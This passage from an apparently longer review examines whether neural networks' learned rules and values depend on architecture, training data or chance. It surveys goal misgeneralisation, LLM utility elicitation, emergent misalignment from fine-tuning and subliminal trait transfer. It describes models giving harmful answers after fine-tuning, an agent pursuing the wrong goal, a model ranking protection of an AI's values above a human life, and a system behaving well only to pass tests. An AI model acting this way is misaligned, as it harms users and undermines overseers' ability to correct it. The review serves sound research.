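In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the transformer, its objective and the 50 random seeds the same, and changed the statements that the networks copied in training. When no statement had a clause in the middle, such as "who doesn't bark" in "The dog who doesn't bark does bite", none of the 50 networks learned the structural rule for questions. When every statement had one, the networks strongly favoured the rule. These statements, none of which was a question, therefore determined how the networks formed questions.

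When the copied statements were a mixture, the outcome depended on the seed. Some runs settled on a rule, following the structural rule on either every test sentence or none. Others kept switching between the rules throughout training. All the runs were perfect on familiar sentences, so ordinary testing would not have revealed these differences.

The results also depended on the number of different sentence patterns among the copied statements. With fewer than five, the networks memorised the patterns and could not handle new ones. With five to 20, training was unstable. With at least 50, runs reliably settled on the structural rule, provided that the statements had clauses in the middle. The training data can therefore determine which rule a network learns and also remove the chance differences between runs.

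Architecture still matters for this task. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) reports that some transformers have a much stronger preference for structure when they have a stack, a memory suited to nested phrases because it returns the most recent item first. The effect varied by task and was largest for questions.

### Brackets that match in number only

The string "())(" has as many opening brackets as closing ones, but they don't form proper pairs. If a network is trained only on properly paired strings and strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, it can fit the data either by counting the brackets or by checking how they nest.

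In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers on a million strings of this kind. They varied the number of layers, the number of attention heads and the strength of weight decay, which favours smaller weights. For each combination, they used five sets of starting weights and three orders of the examples. Every network got at least 99% of familiar strings right.

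Networks with one layer never learned to check nesting in strings like "())(". Those with two or three layers sometimes counted and sometimes checked nesting, depending on the settings and the seed. Two-layer networks favoured nesting more than three-layer networks did. Li and colleagues also report that recurrent networks favour nesting, in line with earlier studies.

A few one-layer networks classified the unfamiliar strings by the first bracket alone, answering yes if it was an opening one. That rule fails on half of the incorrect strings in training, so the networks can't have been using it there. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early in training, and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar strings. If so, this is a form of path dependence.

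### A coin at the end of the level

A preference between two grammar rules is very different from a value. The goals of game-playing agents are more like values, because these agents act and receive rewards.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers tested the agent on levels where the coin was somewhere else, it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. It had kept its abilities but was pursuing the wrong goal, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

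An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, and found that theirs missed the real one slightly less often. In *CoinRun* (2023), another team trained an agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. It got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. That small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

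Small changes to the training levels had large effects. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the levels, the agent went to the coin much more often in the tests. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a similar experiment in which the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of the training level, which was enough for the agent to find it anywhere in the level.

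Langosco and colleagues found other mistaken goals in mazes:

- A mouse that always found its cheese in the top right corner went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Varying the position a little during training helped less than in CoinRun, and the mouse kept relying on the corner until the cheese could appear over quite a large area.
- An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, leaving out mazes where it had to cross the line to get there.
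- An agent that used keys to open chests, and received a reward only for the chests, had trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

The yellow gem is a cue-conflict test for an agent that acts, and the agent followed colour rather than shape.

Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour with several random seeds, so these results did not depend much on chance. Architecture may still matter, because agents with the same architecture may behave alike partly because of it. The researchers expected agents to learn goals that suit the network's inductive biases, and named a different inductive bias as one possible remedy. But these experiments compared sets of levels, not types of network.

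To test Chan's example in CoinRun, researchers would have to train convolutional and transformer agents on the same recorded games with the same rewards, using several random seeds for each architecture. They would check that both architectures could learn to find a coin in any position, and then see which agents ran past it.

### A hundred copies of BERT

Chan's main example of path dependence in a real network is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, by Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen. BERT is a transformer that Google trained on a large amount of text. The researchers made 100 copies and trained each one to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies trained on the same examples and differed only in the order of those examples and in the starting weights of the small final layer that gives the answer.

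On ordinary test sentences, the copies were almost equally accurate, scoring between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. A network that uses only which words appear would get these pairs wrong. The copies' accuracy on them ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

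McCoy, Min and Linzen suggested that a network with weak inductive biases is about equally likely to learn any of many different solutions, and that stronger biases might make the copies behave more alike. If they are right, architecture can affect how much the results depend on chance, even if it does not determine the outcome of any single run.

### Two doors

Chan's greedy learner keeps choosing the first option that gives it any reward, so a chance event can have a permanent effect. Suppose a poor door gives a reward of 1 every time and a rich door gives 10. The learner starts with a value of 0 for both, chooses its first door at random, and afterwards always opens the door with the higher value. After each visit, it moves that door's value a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. If it opens the poor door first, that door's value rises to 0.1 while the rich door's stays at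 0, so it never opens the rich door.

If it opens the poor door first, that door's value rises to 0.1 and the rich door's stays at 0. It therefore opens the poor door again, which raises the value to 0.19, and it keeps choosing that door as the value approaches 1. In 100 visits it collects 100 instead of 1,000. Half of all such learners end up this way, and they differ from the rest only in their first random choice.

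This trap does not depend on the type of network. A transformer and a convolutional network would fall into it equally often if both kept a separate value for each door. So the outcome can depend entirely on chance rather than architecture, and the two parts of the sixth thesis do not contradict each other.

They can still diverge if their wiring differs slightly. Suppose the rich door is three times as wide as the poor one, and a second learner can use the doors' widths. It keeps a number for each door and one shared weight, all starting at 0. It values the poor door at that door's number plus the shared weight, and the rich door at that door's number plus three times the shared weight. After each visit, the visited door's number changes by a tenth of the error, and the shared weight changes by a tenth of the error times the door's width. The table shows what happens if both learners open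 the poor door first.

| | First learner: poor, rich | Second learner: poor, rich |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| After the first visit | 0.1, 0 | 0.2, 0.3 |
| Second choice | poor door | rich door |
| After the second visit | 0.19, 0 | 3.11, 10 |
| From then on | poor door | rich door |

The second learner ends up at the rich door whichever door it opens first. Both learners can represent any pair of values, start with the same values and choose in the same way. The wiring alone determines whether the first random choice has a lasting effect.

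The learners also differ when their experience is identical, as Chan's example requires. Suppose both train on a long recording of someone opening only the poor door. The first learner ends up valuing the poor door at 1 and the rich one at 0. The second ends up with 0.5 for the poor door's own number and 0.5 for the shared weight, so it values the poor door at 1 and the rich one at 1.5. Given a free choice, the first learner opens the poor door and the second opens the rich one.

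The shared weight helps here only because the wider door gives the larger reward. If the wider door gave the smaller reward, a second learner that opened it first would value it at 1 and the narrow door at 0.3 and would never switch, so chance would again affect the outcome.

### If chance matters, why wouldn't architecture?

The most plausible way to reconcile the two parts of the sixth thesis is to compare odds instead of single outcomes. Training data and rewards usually leave only a few rules that a network is likely to learn, and chance determines which one it learns in a particular run. The claim about architecture would then mean that changing the architecture doesn't change which rules are likely or the odds of each.

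To test this, researchers need many runs of each architecture. Suppose two architectures each have a 50% chance of learning the structural rule, and someone trains five networks of each. About 7% of the time, at least four networks of one architecture will learn the rule and at most one of the other will. With 50 or 100 runs of each, such a lopsided split is very unlikely to happen by chance.

On this test, the claim holds in some cases and fails in others. On the tense task, every recurrent design that McCoy and colleagues could assess followed the nearest noun almost every time, so the odds were about the same. But on the question task, the simple recurrent network and the LSTM had very different odds. A transformer's depth also changed the odds, for both questions and brackets. With only one layer, the list of rules also changed, since none of those networks checked nesting. A defender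 could attribute the one-layer result to limited capability. That would not explain the difference between the two recurrent designs, since both were perfect on familiar sentences and a recurrent network can learn the structural rule when the data require it.

All of these networks are small, and larger ones trained on more varied data might have more similar odds. But varied data also reduce the effect of chance, as they did when Qin and colleagues used at least 50 sentence patterns. The seed and the architecture both affect the choices that the data leave open, so they should tend to matter in the same situations. Values can be very path dependent and yet independent of architecture, as the first learner shows, but this seems likely to be a special case.

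### Whether training removes odd values

Chan doubted that path dependence would matter as much as shard theorists expect. He argued that training a system to get high reward on many kinds of task strongly favors doing whatever gets reward. If an accident of training gave the system a peculiar value, that value would eventually reduce its reward, and training or testing would select against it. He made an exception for a system that behaves well only to pass its tests. He also expected that fewer misleading cues would match the reward on every task as the number of training tasks grew.

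If Chan is right, the same process should remove peculiar values that come from the architecture. Capable systems with different architectures would then end up with similar values because they had similar rewards.

Turner objected that an argument from selection needs an account of the mechanism. He imagined a gunsmith who knows about natural selection but little about animals. The gunsmith reasons that wolves with sniper rifles would be much fitter than other wolves, and concludes that wolves will evolve rifles. Wolves would benefit from rifles, but no series of mutations would produce them.

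He had two more specific objections. The first is that rewards select equally for every goal that would have earned the same rewards so far. Training on human approval favours a system whose goal is approval, but it equally favours one whose goal is approval until next year and something quite different after that. Arguing that training would favour the first goal because it is simpler requires a claim about how networks learn, not only about selection. The second objection is that training can only reinforce what an agent has done. If a glitch in a game gave a million points for a sequence of 300 exact moves, an agent would almost certainly never find it, so training would not produce agents that use it.

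Another participant replied that trained agents usually keep earning high scores when a game starts from a new position, so they probably pursue something close to the reward. Turner partly agreed. He estimated a roughly 2 to 5% chance that agents would decide mainly by something very close to reward, but about a 60% chance that they would value reward at least somewhat for its own sake. He added that he could easily change his mind.

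The CoinRun results suggest that selection works well on differences that affect reward during training, as Chan expected, but can't act on differences that don't, as Turner argued. Agents trained for 200 million steps kept running to the right, because that had always earned the reward. Putting the coin elsewhere in 2% of levels greatly weakened the habit. How much training leaves open depends on how thoroughly the training tasks separate the intended goal from others.

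However, Turner's position does little to support the architecture claim. If the outcome depends on the details of how a network learns, its architecture is one of those details. A commenter who strongly agreed with him about selection likewise wrote that what an agent does outside training depends strongly on the selection process and the architecture.

### How many minds fit the same training

A similar argument took place in 2025, after Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of building AI far more capable than people. An article about that danger had compared the training data to a small coloured shape and the trained AI to a much larger black one. Many different black shapes can fit the same coloured one, so developers can't know which they will get.

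A critic in the online discussion replied that this leaves out inductive bias. Many settings of the weights fit the data, but most of them may compute nearly the same function, because networks are biased toward simple functions. He mentioned findings that different models learn representations similar enough for one to use another's, and that a continuous path of weights with low error often connects the results of separate training runs. He thought these findings count against the book's suggestion that repeating the training might give an AI different preferences each time.

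His opponent answered that more than one simple function could fit the data, and that the simplest might not be the one the developers wanted. The critic did not deny this, but said that choosing the wrong data is a different problem from having countless minds to choose between, and that the picture of the shapes was a bad argument even if its conclusion was true.

The experiments with ambiguous data support each of them on a different point. Nearly all of Li and colleagues' 270 transformers counted, checked nesting or looked at the first bracket, so the critic is right that the number of ways to fit the data greatly overstates the number of likely outcomes. But the seed could still determine whether a transformer counted or checked nesting, which are very different rules. Two networks connected by a path of low training error could also follow different rules, since both rules fit the training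 data perfectly.

Whether nesting or counting is the simpler rule for a network seems to depend on the network's architecture. Weight decay should strengthen a preference for simplicity, and Li and colleagues found that it made the networks more consistent. But it pushed transformers with two layers towards nesting and those with one or three towards counting.

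## Whether different language models come to prefer the same things

Researchers can ask a large language model directly which of two outcomes it would prefer. This lets them measure something much closer to a value than a preference for one grammar rule over another, and compare models from many companies.

### Turning choices into numbers

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The outcomes ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Language models' answers are partly random, so the researchers asked each question ten times. They also asked it with the options in the opposite order. For each pair, they then calculated the percentage of answers that favored each outcome.

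They then looked for a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. To allow for inconsistent answers, they assumed that an outcome's utility varies from one question to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A program adjusts the means and variances until these probabilities match the observed percentages as closely as possible.

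Suppose a model chooses a 10% fall in global poverty over $500,000 in 79% of its answers, and chooses the money over a kayak in 93%. Suppose also, for simplicity, that every outcome has a variance of 0.5, so the square root is always 1. Φ(0.8) is 0.79 and Φ(1.5) is 0.93, so the utility of the fall in poverty must be 0.8 higher than that of the money, which must be 1.5 higher than that of the kayak. Only the differences matter, so we can set the kayak's utility at 0, which puts the money at 1.5 and the fall in poverty at 2.3.

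These numbers predict that the model will choose the fall in poverty over the kayak 99% of the time, since Φ(2.3) is 0.99. If it does, the same numbers fit all three comparisons. If it usually chooses the kayak, its preferences are circular and no utility function can fit them. Researchers can therefore test how coherent a model's preferences are by fitting utilities to some comparisons and checking how well they predict the rest.

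### More coherent and more alike

Mazeika and colleagues used 500 outcomes and reported results for 23 models, although their appendix lists 33. The models included versions of GPT, Claude, Grok, Llama and Qwen. The more capable a model was, as measured by a broad multiple-choice exam, the better a utility function fitted its choices. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes showed circular preferences, where a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

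Mazeika and colleagues compared each pair of models by taking the cosine similarity of the models' lists of utilities, which is 1 when the lists are proportional. More capable models had more similar utilities, even when they came from different families. The researchers show this in a grid of similarities and give no single figure for the increase. They suggest that overlapping training text is the cause, by analogy with the Platonic representation hypothesis, but they did not test this by varying the text or the architecture.

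Some of the convergence may come from ability. A weak model that always picks "A" is failing to express any values, not showing unusual ones. More capable models understand the options well enough that they all put the asteroid near the bottom. The 2024 defence of shard theory excludes differences of this kind from the claim about architecture.

Models can also have a high similarity despite important disagreements. If one model gives three outcomes utilities of 1, 0 and −1, and another gives them 0, 1 and −1, the models disagree about which outcome is best, but their cosine similarity is still 0.5 because they agree about the worst. Adding more outcomes that both models rank the same way would raise the similarity further.

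The most widely discussed results concern how models trade one good against another. The researchers fitted the curve U = a ln N + b to the utility of saving N lives in a given country. If two countries both have a = 1, but b is 2.3 higher for the second, then one life in the second has the same utility as N lives in the first when ln N = 2.3, or N is about 10. They reported roughly this rate for GPT-4o, with ten American lives equal to one Japanese life. A modest difference in utility can therefore produce a large exchange rate, and with a = 0.5, the same gap in b would mean about 100 lives.

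### Wording, order and the chance to stay neutral

When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often answered "A" regardless of which outcome was labelled "A", while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model forced to choose expresses indifference by always giving the same letter. They combined the answers from both orders and counted such cases as ties, which made the utility function better at predicting other choices in many models. The rankings from GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same when the researchers asked the questions in seven languages, changed the punctuation and labels, or placed long software logs before the question.

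In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint. It favoured some countries over others, as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When they added a fifth point meaning "no preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

This is a serious objection to the exchange rates, but it does not prove that the model is impartial. Assistant training may teach a model to say that all lives are equal without removing a bias that affects its other choices. Mazeika and colleagues had already observed that GPT-4o may deny such a preference when asked directly. The model answers differently in the two formats, and neither shows what it would do if it had to divide a limited supply of medicine.

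The task around a question matters too. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, put forced choices to five models, sometimes alone and sometimes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. They compared 50 outcomes:

- The overall order hardly changed. The correlation between the rankings in two contexts averaged 0.96, where 1 means an identical order.
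- On average, 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts.
- For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.
- When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. With no writing task, it did so in none.

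When a model writes a Reddit post, its choices may reflect what the person posting would say rather than a change in its own preferences, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate the two. Their results still make the earlier convergence less impressive. The broad order that models can agree on is stable and mostly obvious, but the finer rankings that would distinguish their values depend heavily on the setting.

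Context also affected the five models in similar ways. In a separate test on countries, all of them favoured richer countries more when the question stood alone and poorer ones more in the video script. At least one of the models was a mixture of experts, a transformer variant that sends each piece of text through only some of its parts, but this design had no distinctive effect on stability. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in shopping, where every model tested chose premium products more often when the prompt suggested buying for pleasure than for practical use.

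### Do stated preferences predict conduct?

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that the utilities predict more than whether a model answers "A" or "B", but the test still covers only what models say.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether a model would work harder for an outcome it ranks highly. They first replicated the coherence result by repeating the forced choices with seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

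They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations, as if for a competition. They promised that if the work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the work without being shown the promise. The table shows how often the judges preferred the first version in each comparison, excluding ties.

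| Comparison | First version preferred |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The appeal for effort shows that the models could do better work and that the judges could recognise it. But promising a reward the model had ranked highly made no reliable difference compared with promising none. Promises of harmful outcomes made the work worse, so the models were not just ignoring what they were promised. Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because developers had probably trained models against them. An aversion from training can therefore affect a model's behaviour, even though its ranking from forced choices does not.

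The test covers only one way a preference could matter. A person who votes for a policy may not write a better essay when someone offers to fund that policy. Zhou and Ackerman cite work from the same year by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared preferences fitted to direct answers with choices in games. The most consistent mismatch was in how much money the model won for itself. Forced choices therefore seem to reveal a real regularity in models' stated preferences, but only part of it carries over to their behavior.

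### Agreement depends on the question

Some comparisons of newer models find similar preferences, and others find different ones. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Values Dashboard*, from the group behind *Utility Engineering*, uses forced choices to rank people, companies and countries by how much models such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 favour them. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) describes these rankings as nearly identical across models.

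But *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, an online analysis, reports that Claude's and Grok's rankings of values are negatively correlated, so one tends to rank lower what the other ranks higher. Each question sets one value against another, which leaves out the easy comparisons that all capable models answer alike. This probably explains much of the difference.

The Economist gave 25 models the World Values Survey, which researchers use to compare beliefs across countries. According to a summary by the investor Tunguz (2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 gave nearly the same answers, while DeepSeek R1's answers differed widely from those of the later DeepSeek V4 Flash. If the summary is right, two transformers from one company can differ more in their stated values than two from different companies.

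Size may also have an effect. *Large Means Left* (2025) compared models' political opinions with the positions of parties and found that larger models were consistently further left than smaller ones. But size changes ability as well as architecture, and a model that interprets a policy more accurately may answer differently for that reason alone.

### The same mistakes and the same words

Models can also agree on questions that don't ask about their preferences. Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. Models with the same developer or architecture shared more errors, but large, accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. The architectures compared were mostly versions of the transformer, so the result provides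 little evidence about Chan's example.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. They also found that a model judging others gives higher scores to those whose mistakes resemble its own. This is a kind of preference, and it could matter when developers use one model to check another. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) used the same measure of agreement to compare one model's answers in several languages. The answers agreed more on science than on subjects where cultures differ, so agreement about facts is a poor guide to agreement about values.

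Open-ended questions come closer to measuring taste. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues gave models about 26,000 such questions and found that different models often produced very similar answers. Parikh cites a later critique by Schaeffer and colleagues, who showed that the study's measure counted 20 to 32% of pairs of genuinely different answers as similar. Some of the similarity between models remained under their stricter test.

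Parikh avoided the problem by asking for single words. He gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", usually eight times each, and counted exact matches. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. When asked for any word, they answered "serendipity" 46% of the time. For 28 of the 96 requests, one answer made up at least 80% of the responses.

Word frequency alone does not explain the models' choices. "Potato" is more common in writing than "carrot", but only 4 of 828 answers named it as a vegetable. If models had picked from the same answers in proportion to how common the words are, the favourite in each category would have received 12% of the answers on average, instead of 63%. The models also agreed with one another more than people do in 18 of the 20 categories for which Parikh had human data.

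Choosing which sentences are worth marking takes more judgement. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared the sentences that models picked from 120 web documents with those that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. On their scale, agreement between two models from 2024 was 0.056, and agreement between two from 2026 was 0.178. The later models agreed with readers about as much as readers agree with one another, but they agreed with each other more than four times as much.

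Much of this uniformity seems to appear during assistant training. Parikh examined saved versions of open models from different stages of training and found that they moved most towards the common answers when developers trained them on example conversations. Lightly trained models gave the most unusual answers. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports that base models, which have only learned to predict text, already produce similar metaphors when the prompt makes them answer like an assistant. Training on conversations may therefore select a pattern the base models already shared.

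### Why agreement between transformers does not settle the question

Developers train the models in these comparisons on much of the same public text, which increasingly includes writing by other models. They then use similar methods to train the models to be helpful, harmless assistants. Nearly all the models are also transformers.

These models have similar training data and similar architectures, so we would expect them to prefer the same things whether data determines values or architecture matters. Their agreement, however strong, therefore cannot favour one view over the other. It would be more informative if a network with a very different architecture learned the same preferences from the same text.

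A transformer can express very different preferences depending on its prompt, so its architecture does not fix the preferences it expresses. Mazeika and colleagues instructed a single Llama model to answer as various American politicians. The utilities it gave as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with those it gave as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and 0.13 with those it gave as Donald Trump. Only the prompt changed between roles, while the architecture and weights stayed the same. Architecture could still affect which preferences a model has when nobody assigns it a role.

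### Designs other than the transformer

No published study appears to have measured the preferences of a transformer and a Mamba model trained on the same text, a test that would resemble the one Betker proposed. Nor does any appear to have done so for a transformer and a recurrent language model with matched training. The closest evidence is about social bias, and each piece of it has a different problem.

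*MambaLRP* (2024) examined how much models rely on gendered words in a collection of medical biographies. Two Mamba models relied on them less than three transformers (GPT-2, T5 and RoBERTa) did, and the larger Mamba model relied on them least. But the models' pretraining text differed, which could explain the result. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that sensitivity to inputs designed to reveal bias is concentrated in one closely connected group of internal features in Mamba and spread more widely in GPT-2. This difference in mechanism does not show which model is more biased.

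Text-diffusion models start with hidden words and fill them in over several steps, instead of writing from left to right. LLaDA, one of the best-known, uses a transformer, so comparing it with an ordinary language model would mainly test the effects of its training task and its way of producing text, not its architecture. *TESS 2* (2025), which introduced another text-diffusion model, left open whether findings about harmful and biased text in ordinary models also apply to diffusion models.

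*Beyond Model Weights* (2026) found that LLaDA's score on a test of social bias changed with the number of words it filled in at each step and the rule for choosing which words to hide again. The score changed even when the researchers removed all randomness from its answers. These settings don't alter the model's weights or architecture, and an ordinary language model has no equivalent of them. If a diffusion model and an ordinary one gave different answers about what they prefer, researchers would first have to rule out the way each produces its text as the cause.

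A fair test would again need matched training text, several seeds of each architecture and equally capable models. All the models would also need the same assistant training, because base models often fail to answer a forced choice. The test would include a neutral option and leave out comparisons with an obvious answer. If preferences differed no more between architectures than between seeds, that would be the first direct support for the architecture claim in language models.

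## The same fine-tuning data given to different language models

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It costs far less than training a model from scratch, so researchers can give the same examples to several language models and compare what they learn. These experiments are the closest existing tests of whether different networks learn the same values from the same data.

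Nearly all the models are transformers, however. Llama, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo come from different developers and differ in size, in the text they trained on earlier and in the weights they start fine-tuning with, but their architectures differ only in details. If two of them respond differently to the same examples, earlier training is a more likely cause than architecture. Similar responses would only weakly support the architecture claim.

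### Bad advice that spreads

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several models on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time on a set of eight questions. The effect was weaker in most of the open models.

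Later that year, Edward Turner and colleagues replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, including some with about a billion weights or fewer, all became misaligned well beyond the subject they had trained on. The highest rate of misaligned answers was around 40%.

The training examples fit at least two rules: give bad medical advice, or give harmful answers in general. Because the examples don't distinguish between these rules, questions on other subjects work as a cue-conflict test. All three model families extended the harmful behavior to other subjects, at least in part. The choice between these rules is much closer to a value than the choice between shape and texture, because the answers affect people.

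Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, examined how far the effects of fine-tuning spread beyond the training examples. They tested six Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models on 822 prompts that a model could answer harmfully. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt was from the training examples in the model's internal representation. After fine-tuning, another language model rated the harmfulness of the answers. Prompts closer to the examples tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

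The three families followed a similar pattern, but each model had its own measure of distance, which came from its earlier training. If two models represent a question about loneliness differently, the same fine-tuning data could affect their answers to different degrees.

The same bad lesson can also affect one model differently depending on the format of the examples. Li and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers by an average of 52.5%. In an OLMo model, the direction of the internal change produced by bad medical advice was similar to that produced by bad financial advice (a cosine of 0.77) but unrelated to that produced by insecure code (−0.04).

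### Why the general lesson is easier

Anna Soligo and colleagues investigated why models learn the general rule. They could train a model to give bad medical advice and still behave well elsewhere, but only by penalizing changes to its answers on other subjects. Compared with this narrow solution, the general one fit the examples equally well with a smaller change in the weights, which they called efficiency. It also lost less accuracy when they disturbed the weights at random, which they called stability.

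Training therefore favours the rule that the model can represent more easily, and this inductive bias probably depends on earlier training. A model trained on a lot of human writing already represents harmful intent as a single concept, so fine-tuning can strengthen that concept more easily than it can teach the model to act on it only in medicine.

The bias is hard to remove by changing the training procedure. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the size of the training steps rose and fell. No schedule made the model behave meaningfully better elsewhere without also making it fit the advice less well.

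A model's internal activity before fine-tuning also partly predicted which questions it would later answer harmfully. On two large sets of questions, the predictions accounted for 20 to 50% of the variation in the scores. The rest must have had other sources, including the training data, since the same model showed different patterns of harmful answers after training on different datasets.

### A love of owls in lists of numbers

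In emergent misalignment, different models learn roughly the same thing from the same data. In subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, they can learn different things. The basic experiment has four steps:

1. The researchers tell a model, the teacher, that it loves owls, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers.
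3. They fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on thousands of the remaining lists, without mentioning owls.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, using many different wordings.

In Cloud's experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, the student named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before training and about 60% afterwards. When the teacher and student came from different base models, the student generally did not pick up the teacher's preference.

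Skills also seem to transfer through ordinary answers only when the teacher and student share a base model. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model that was good at counting letters answered ordinary requests, and a student with the same base model got better at counting by training on the answers. A Nemotron student got 9.5% of the counting questions right, compared with 9.3% for a control student taught by an untrained teacher.

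### Why shared weights carry a trait

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about the simplest case, in which the teacher and student start from the same weights and each takes one small training step. The proof relies only on the fact that a small change Δ in the weights changes the outputs by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each output depends on each weight.

1. The teacher learns the trait by taking a small step Δ_T that reduces its error on the trait.
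2. The same step changes its outputs on unrelated inputs, such as number lists, by JΔ_T.
3. The student takes a small step to bring its own outputs closer to the teacher's. For squared error, this step is Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, where η is the step size and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged.
4. Multiplying the two steps together gives Δ_T · Δ_S = η‖JΔ_T‖². This is a positive number times a squared length, so it can't be negative.

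The student therefore never moves against the teacher's direction, whatever inputs it trains on. If the product is positive, a small enough step also reduces the student's error on the trait.

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b. The strength of its preference for owls is a, and it outputs the number a + b. Training a teacher model to prefer owls raises a by 0.1, which also raises its number by 0.1. A student model with the same starting weights as the teacher is then trained to match the teacher's new number. Both weights affect the number equally, so training raises each by 0.05, and the student's preference for owls rises by 0.05.

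A different model might produce the number b − a. To raise that number by 0.1, training raises b by 0.05 and lowers a by 0.05, so this student's preference for owls weakens. In a real network, the starting weights determine how changing each weight affects the outputs, so two copies of one architecture with different random starting weights can differ in the way these two models do.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) tested whether students could learn a teacher's task from outputs unrelated to it. Students that shared the teacher's starting weights reached 75.16% accuracy on the task. Those with other starting weights reached 9.52%, hardly better than the 8.37% of students that did not learn from the teacher.

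The theorem covers one small training step, but real training takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the proof as applying only to weights near the shared starting point. As the teacher moves further from that point, its outputs at first give the student a clearer signal, but eventually J changes so much that copying them may no longer move the student in the same direction as the teacher.

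Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that telling a language model it loves cats has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. The vector makes the model talk about cats, but it also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. A student model of the same kind, trained on those numbers, can reproduce the changes by learning a similar vector, which also makes it love cats. In a different kind of model, the vector for cats has different side effects. Blank and colleagues found that adding an OLMo model's own steering vectors to it made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same traits.

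### How much has to be shared

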